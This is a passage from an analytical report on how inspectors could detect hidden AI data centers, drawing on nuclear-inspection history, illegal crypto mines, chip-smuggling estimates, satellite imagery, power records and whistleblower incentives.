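In May 2021, British police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, expecting a cannabis farm. They had heard that many people were visiting at different times of day, and had seen wiring and ventilation ducts. A police drone had then detected a lot of heat coming from the building. Inside, officers found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on an illegal connection to the power supply.

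The drone detected heat, but heat alone could not distinguish computers from the lamps of a cannabis farm, so the police learned which it was only when the door was opened. A typical mining machine of that period drew between one and three kilowatts, so the unit probably used 100 to 300 kilowatts. A data center of that size has hardly any distinctive features in a satellite image. A drone at close range could still detect the heat, but the police already knew which roof to fly over.

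Malaysia has searched on a much larger scale. In November 2025 its energy ministry reported that illegal cryptocurrency mines had cost the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, about 4.6 billion ringgit (roughly $1.1 billion) from 2020 to August 2025. Investigators had found the mines at 13,827 premises. Officers use drones to look for unexplained heat and carry sensors on the ground to detect unusual power use. Neighbors also report suspicious noise.

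Some arithmetic indicates how small these sites are. The average loss is about 333,000 ringgit per site. If a stolen kilowatt-hour is worth half a ringgit (a rough figure), that comes to 665,000 kilowatt-hours:

665,000 / 8,760 hours in a year = 76 kilowatts

Operators therefore stole, on average, as much electricity per site as 76 H100-equivalents would use in a year, though some mines ran for more or less than a year.

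Sites that steal electricity are easier to find because the electricity company can measure how much power enters a neighborhood through a transformer and subtract what customers' meters record. Some of the difference is ordinary loss in the wires, but a large gap points to an illegal connection and leaves inspectors only a few streets to check. A government hiding its own data center could meter the power correctly and list the site under another name, so this comparison would not expose it. The Malaysian figures are therefore good evidence that a utility can find small sites when it cooperates, but little evidence of what would happen when it doesn't.

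The published total also includes only successful searches. Outsiders can't calculate how often the heat or power readings were wrong without the number of raids that found nothing.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

The location of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis was publicly known, but the number of gas turbines beside it was disputed. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. An environmental law group commissioned a flight over the site, and a photograph from March 31, 2025, showed 35 turbines. Soon afterward, the group published thermal images showing heat coming from 33 of them, which countered the suggestion that the extra turbines were idle.

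After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines. Local authorities approved 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists takes this as a sign that the company was complying. That is reasonable for that site on that day, but a count at one site can't show whether an operator has moved the pollution to another. By the end of the year, turbines for xAI's second data center were polluting the air from across the state line in Mississippi.

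The flight worked quickly because an outside group could hire a plane and photograph a private company's property, which it could not have done over a military base.

### Where the first lead came from

Only one of the main cases clearly began with a satellite image, and it was a false alarm.

| Case | First known lead | What imagery added | What was there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumchang-ri | satellite images | the lead itself | empty tunnels |
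| Dair Alzour | signs of North Korean help | a building in the right region | a reactor |
| Natanz | intelligence or an opposition group | support for the tip | an enrichment plant |
| Fordow | undisclosed intelligence | dates of construction | an enrichment plant |
| Iraq, about 30 sites | mixed intelligence | some of the evidence | no weapons of mass destruction |
| Sandwell | visitors, wiring and ducts | heat on the roof | a Bitcoin mine |
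| Memphis | a publicly known site | a count of turbines | more turbines than the permits on offer |

Baker finds a similar pattern in a wider review. He counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. None of the four investigations began mainly with the agency's routine procedures. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, they began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN had granted the inspectors special powers after the Gulf War. Nearly all of these cases come from countries without an Additional Protocol, so the agency might do better where a protocol gives it broader rights to information and access.

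A tip to the IAEA may still have come from satellite images, since the agencies that supply tips own the best satellites and rarely explain how they know something. The IAEA began using satellite images only in the 1990s. The record is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded government could find by searching images, but it suggests that an international inspectorate should not expect to find much without help. Glaser and Niemeyer describe a similar sequence, in which other intelligence identifies a candidate, satellites then monitor it more closely, and old images show its history.

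The table is a small selection of famous cases, so it can't support percentages, including a rate for how often suspicions were wrong. The intelligence was right about Dair Alzour, Natanz and Fordow, and wrong about Kumchang-ri and Iraq. That is two mistakes in four by country, but by site it is three correct suspicions against more than 30 wrong ones, nearly all of them in Iraq. Even the country figure is too low to justify treating a suspicion as proof. The Sandwell police were wrong about the crime they expected but right that someone was stealing power.

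### The sites nobody found

The record also leaves out facilities that have not been found, so it is not enough to calculate a detection rate. Suppose investigators have found four secret plants. The detection rate is 40% if ten were built and 100% if only those four were built, but the record is the same in both cases.

Some real sites escape detection and are revealed only later. According to Baker, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones, and the agency did not notice. The newest example is the Syrian uranium, which no inspector had seen before the government changed and which might still be missing from the record if Assad had stayed in power. Such cases give only a minimum for the number of misses.

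Baker gives two reasons to think that few large nuclear secrets remain. Countries that acquire nuclear weapons usually want others to know, because a secret weapon deters nobody, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI. A government could use a hidden data center to find flaws in foreign computer systems or to speed up its weapons research, and it would have good reason to hide where the results came from.

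He also finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but they have faced few known tests. He wrote in 2023 that no country was known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while an Additional Protocol was in force. The system may have deterred every country that considered it, or a country may have succeeded without being detected.

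False alarms are also missing from the record. Intelligence agencies presumably drop many candidates after a second look at the images and publish nothing about them. Kumchang-ri is famous because someone leaked the story to a newspaper. A false-alarm rate that leaves out these rejections could be too low as a measure of the first filter, or too high as a measure of the whole process.

Discovery times have the same bias, since undiscovered sites have no discovery date. Even so, the times for known sites are long. At Dair Alzour, about five years passed between the start of construction and the discovery of an unexplained building in satellite images, and identifying the building took roughly another year. At Fordow, three years passed between the restart of construction and the public announcement. By comparison, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training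 run in four months.

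## Deliberate hiding and the evidence it leaves

The operator of a hidden data center can learn how searches work and choose the site's location, size and appearance to avoid detection. But the operator still needs chips, electricity, cooling and workers, and getting them leaves evidence that doesn't depend on what the building looks like.

### An opponent who knows the method

Suppose a search finds 90% of ordinary-looking sites and 30% of disguised ones. If one site in ten happened to look disguised, the search would find 84% of all sites. That average is reasonable to use when sites are hidden by chance, as in archaeology. But an operator who knows about the weakness will choose the disguise if they can afford it, which leaves the search a 30% chance of finding the site.Only better detection of disguised sites would then improve that chance. Raising the 30% to 60% would double it, at least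 until the operator found a better way to hide the site.

An operator can study published search methods, but intelligence agencies keep theirs secret, so the operator can't be sure which precautions are enough. (The same secrecy makes it hard for a government to show its allies how good its search is.) Search methods may also improve while the site is being planned and built. The operator can't change satellite images that already exist, so if someone develops a better classifier in 2028, searchers can run it on images from 2026 and may find a building site that nobody noticed at the time.

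### Disguised and underground sites

Each way of hiding a site weakens a different part of the search:

| Way of hiding | What it weakens most | What searchers may still see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disguise as ordinary industry | close inspection of images, and scoring | new power connections, steady electricity use, deliveries that don't fit the business |
| Underground | all screening from above | digging, waste rock, power lines, openings for air or water |
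| Underwater | screening once the site is running, and visits by inspectors | shipyards, cable-laying ships, repair trips |

Splitting the computing among many small sites mainly weakens screening, because each site can pass for an ordinary business. However, every extra site needs its own deliveries, power connection and staff.

A satellite can photograph a disguised data center, but analysts looking at the image have no reason to pick it out. They can check whether the activity at a site fits its supposed business. This check could be applied to the aluminum smelters that Scher and colleagues want inspectors to visit. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that draws 100 megawatts should produce about 170 tonnes a day. Seven truckloads of metal should leave the site each day, and about twice that weight of refined ore should arrive. A supposed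 smelter with neither would look odd after a few weeks of images. The check works badly for businesses that handle few goods, such as telephone exchanges, and it fails if a real factory shares the building with the chips.

Converting an older building leaves less visible evidence than constructing a new one. Teague and colleagues point out that staff coming and going would also look ordinary. But a warehouse of 2,000 square meters probably draws less than 100 kilowatts, and 10,000 H100-equivalents would need a hundred times as much. The owner would usually have to install new transformers and a bigger power line, and archived images could show when they appeared.

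An underground site is easiest to notice during digging. Digging out a hall with 2,000 square meters of floor and a six-meter ceiling removes 12,000 cubic meters of rock, or about 1,000 truckloads. The tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea were about 33 times as large, and analysts still misjudged what they were for. In a mining region, 1,000 truckloads might not attract attention. Teague and colleagues note that an operator could pass off the work as mining or civil engineering, or use an existing mine.

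An underground data center still has to get rid of its heat, because rock conducts it away far too slowly. A site with 10 megawatts of chips therefore needs large openings for air or a supply of cooling water. It also needs electricity. Scher and colleagues write that burying a transmission line takes a long time and that the work would be visible to satellites, so they think it unlikely that any large data center now runs on a buried line.

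Ground sensors can help where images fail. Koopmanschap and Barten describe instruments that detect noise, vibrations from fans and compressors, or radio emissions from the computers. These instruments must be near the suspected site, so they are useful for confirming a candidate but not for finding one.

### Underwater sites

Underwater data centers already exist on a small scale. They are usually sealed steel capsules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected to shore by a cable for power and data. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and it drew 240 kilowatts. Teague and colleagues estimated that putting 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each. Each capsule would be larger than any underwater capsule with independently verified specifications.

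Once such a site was running, satellites would probably see nothing. Ordinary cameras and radar can't detect objects 35 meters down, and in most open coastal water the warming at the surface would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Thermal images are more useful over calm, shallow water. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming from the amount of water that flows past the site:

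temperature rise = heat released per second / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

A 150-megawatt site 300 meters wide in a lake 35 meters deep, with a current of half a centimeter per second, warms the water by about 0.7°C. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, it warms that layer by about 2.4°C.

Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, probably from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphones would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. A small underwater drone with sonar could image the capsules, but an alert host would probably detect it. Teague and colleagues suggest that an agreement could provide for seabed microphones or regular drone surveys. If a country rejected such a clause, others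 would have some reason for suspicion.

Construction is much harder to hide. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, and making the capsules takes similar skills. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay heavy power cables. These ships broadcast their positions by radio, and one that switches off its transmitter still shows up in satellite radar images. Searchers could therefore watch a few dozen ships and shipyards instead of a whole coastline. They would miss a cable laid before monitoring began, or one that looked like part of an ordinary commercial project.

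Maintenance may also reveal a site. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Not every interruption needs a technician, and a government could install a lot of spare equipment, but Teague and colleagues expect that repairs would probably bring ships back to the site repeatedly.

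Teague and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than underwater. This is a judgment, since they analyzed the underwater case in detail and the alternatives only briefly. But it seems right, because a technician can drive to a building on land with spare parts. They add that a finished land site may be easier to detect than an underwater one, though they think the greater difficulty of hiding underwater construction probably outweighs this.

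### How large a site could stay hidden?

Scher and colleagues expect searchers to find sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents because of their size, their power use and the public reporting on many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

Very little of this rests on measurements of hidden sites:

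| Claim | What people have measured or counted | What is judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites above 100,000 are hard to hide | the size and power use of known sites | whether a government could disguise one |
| Hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 are possible | one classifier's results on known sites; estimates of chip sales | how much hiding lowers the chance of detection |
| 100,000 underwater is possible but very costly | small underwater sites; interruptions in a training run on land | whether a government would accept the cost |

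The public reporting that Scher and colleagues mention is weak evidence about secret sites, because most of it comes from companies that announce their projects. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is easier to defend but less informative, because hardly any search could rule out a hidden site with full confidence. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement would want to know whether the chance of missing a hidden site is 2% or 50%. Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as under-investigated, and no published test seems to estimate that chance.

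### How chip counts limit a hidden cluster

A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing from everyone's records. Koopmanschap and Barten apply this idea to Epoch AI's data, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have a known owner. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China as a whole and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of these.

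The table shows how the limit falls as tracing improves. It treats each chip as one H100-equivalent, which was about right on average at the end of 2025.

| Share of chips traced | Chips left over | Power if all were at one site | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78% | 4.5 million | 4,500 MW | 3 days |
| 95% | 1 million | 1,000 MW | 12 days |
| 99.5% | 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 months |
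| 99.95% | 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 years |

With a million chips untraced, the limit is not much use on its own. Satellites would probably find a single site that held them all, since it would be one of the largest data centers in the world, but the chips could also be split among ten sites of 100,000. Chip counting would constrain a cheat more than satellites do only after investigators had traced well over 99% of the stock.

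The leftover million is also very uncertain. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. Some of these errors cancel out in the total, but a 5% error in 20.2 million is still about a million chips. The dataset also leaves out chips from smaller designers. It doesn't subtract chips that have broken or that their owners have retired, so some of the leftover million may be scrap. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

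Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also tracks who owns chips but doesn't try to locate them. If a well-known company put some of its chips in a secret site, perhaps on its government's orders, they would still be among the 15.7 million. The limit becomes reliable only when inspectors have counted the chips at the declared sites. Scher and colleagues would therefore send people to the major data centers on the first day of an agreement, before anyone could remove chips. They would aim to monitor clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

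These figures are about a year old. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives a total of roughly 20 million chips shipped by late 2025. The stock has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as many as Koopmanschap and Barten's leftover million. Until governments track new chips from the factory, the number that investigators can't trace will probably keep growing.

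### What smuggling cases reveal

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to about 466,000 chips, or nearly half of the leftover million.

The first method adds up the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in criminal charges and news investigations, then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The correction for undetected smuggling is mostly a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 375,000 at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells. The methods give medians of 530,000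 and 700,000.

That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on news reports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for that year is similar, at 169,000, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS, so the two estimates are not independent.

For someone looking for a hidden site, the way these cases came to light is more useful than the total. In several of them, two records that should have matched did not:

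- **Imports and inventory.** News reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China.
- **Purchases and space.** US prosecutors allege that another company bought far more servers than it could have stored or used.
- **Imports and exports.** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy about 100,000 H100s.

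Records can also reveal much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. No satellite search would find so few chips. But the buyers had little reason to hide the purchases from their own government, which doesn't ban the trade. A secret state project would presumably keep its contracts out of public records.

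### Electricity and supplier records

Electricity records can expose a disguised site if the utility cooperates, but an operator can avoid the grid by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten worry that on-site generation may come to look normal as governments encourage data centers to supply their own electricity.

Generators need a lot of fuel. A diesel generator turns about 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so generating 10 megawatts would take about 60,000 liters a day, or roughly two tanker truckloads. A gas-powered site would need a pipeline or regular deliveries, and the supplier would have records.

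Scher and colleagues would also require several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Foreign inspectors could check a sample of the records. Sales records should work well for tracing chips that a government bought before it thought of hiding them, but less well for chips that it bought through front companies for a secret site.

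Their ratings of how useful each kind of evidence would be to international inspectors, by number of H100-equivalents at the site, are also judgments:

| Evidence | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and aerial images | very | very | somewhat | not listed |
| Power monitoring | very | very | not listed | not listed |
| Supplier records | very | very | very | very |
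| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | very | very | very | very |

Supplier records and whistleblowers keep the same rating as sites get smaller, while physical evidence gets weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about finding small sites, because these employ fewer people and leave fewer traces of any kind.

### Whistleblowers

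Some simple arithmetic supports Koopmanschap and Barten on this point. If *n* people know about a site and each has a probability *q* of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 200 people each have a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. It is also 18% with 200 people if each has a 0.1% chance, which may be closer to the truth for a government that chooses loyal staff and watches them. The formula holds only if people decide independently, but fear of punishment could silence everyone at once.

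An agreement could try to raise *q*. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The model for the rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might have no penalty to share if the violator was a government, so member countries would probably have to fund the rewards.

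Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research that people now do. A secret project might then employ few researchers who could report it. It would still need electricians, builders and cooling technicians, and Scher and colleagues would interview these workers too. Many might not know what the building was for, but they could describe an unusually large cooling system in a supposed warehouse.

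### How a tip shrinks the search

Even a vague tip can save a lot of searching. The country in the earlier example had 200,000 large buildings, and the odds that any one of them was a hidden facility were 1 to 40,000. If that country were the size of China and its buildings were evenly spread, a county of 1,900 square kilometers would have about 40 of them. An informant who said there was a hidden data center in that county would narrow the search to those 40 buildings, and sharp satellite images of the whole county would cost between $29,000 and $570,000.

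The benefit depends on how often such tips are right. The last column assumes that searchers also run the image classifier from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Chance that the tip is right | Chance for each building in the county | Chance for a building the classifier flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tip | 1 in 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1 in 400 | 18% |
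| 50% | 1 in 80 | 53% |

Many tips are wrong, as UN inspectors found when they visited about 30 sites in Iraq that intelligence agencies had suggested. But even tips that are wrong nine times out of ten improve the odds about as much as the classifier does.

A tip that narrows the search to 40 buildings is even more valuable if the operator has designed the data center to fool the classifier. Analysts can check 40 buildings individually, using old images, electricity records and delivery traffic, without relying on the classifier. If those checks were inconclusive, inspectors allowed 20 visits a year could enter all 40 within two years.
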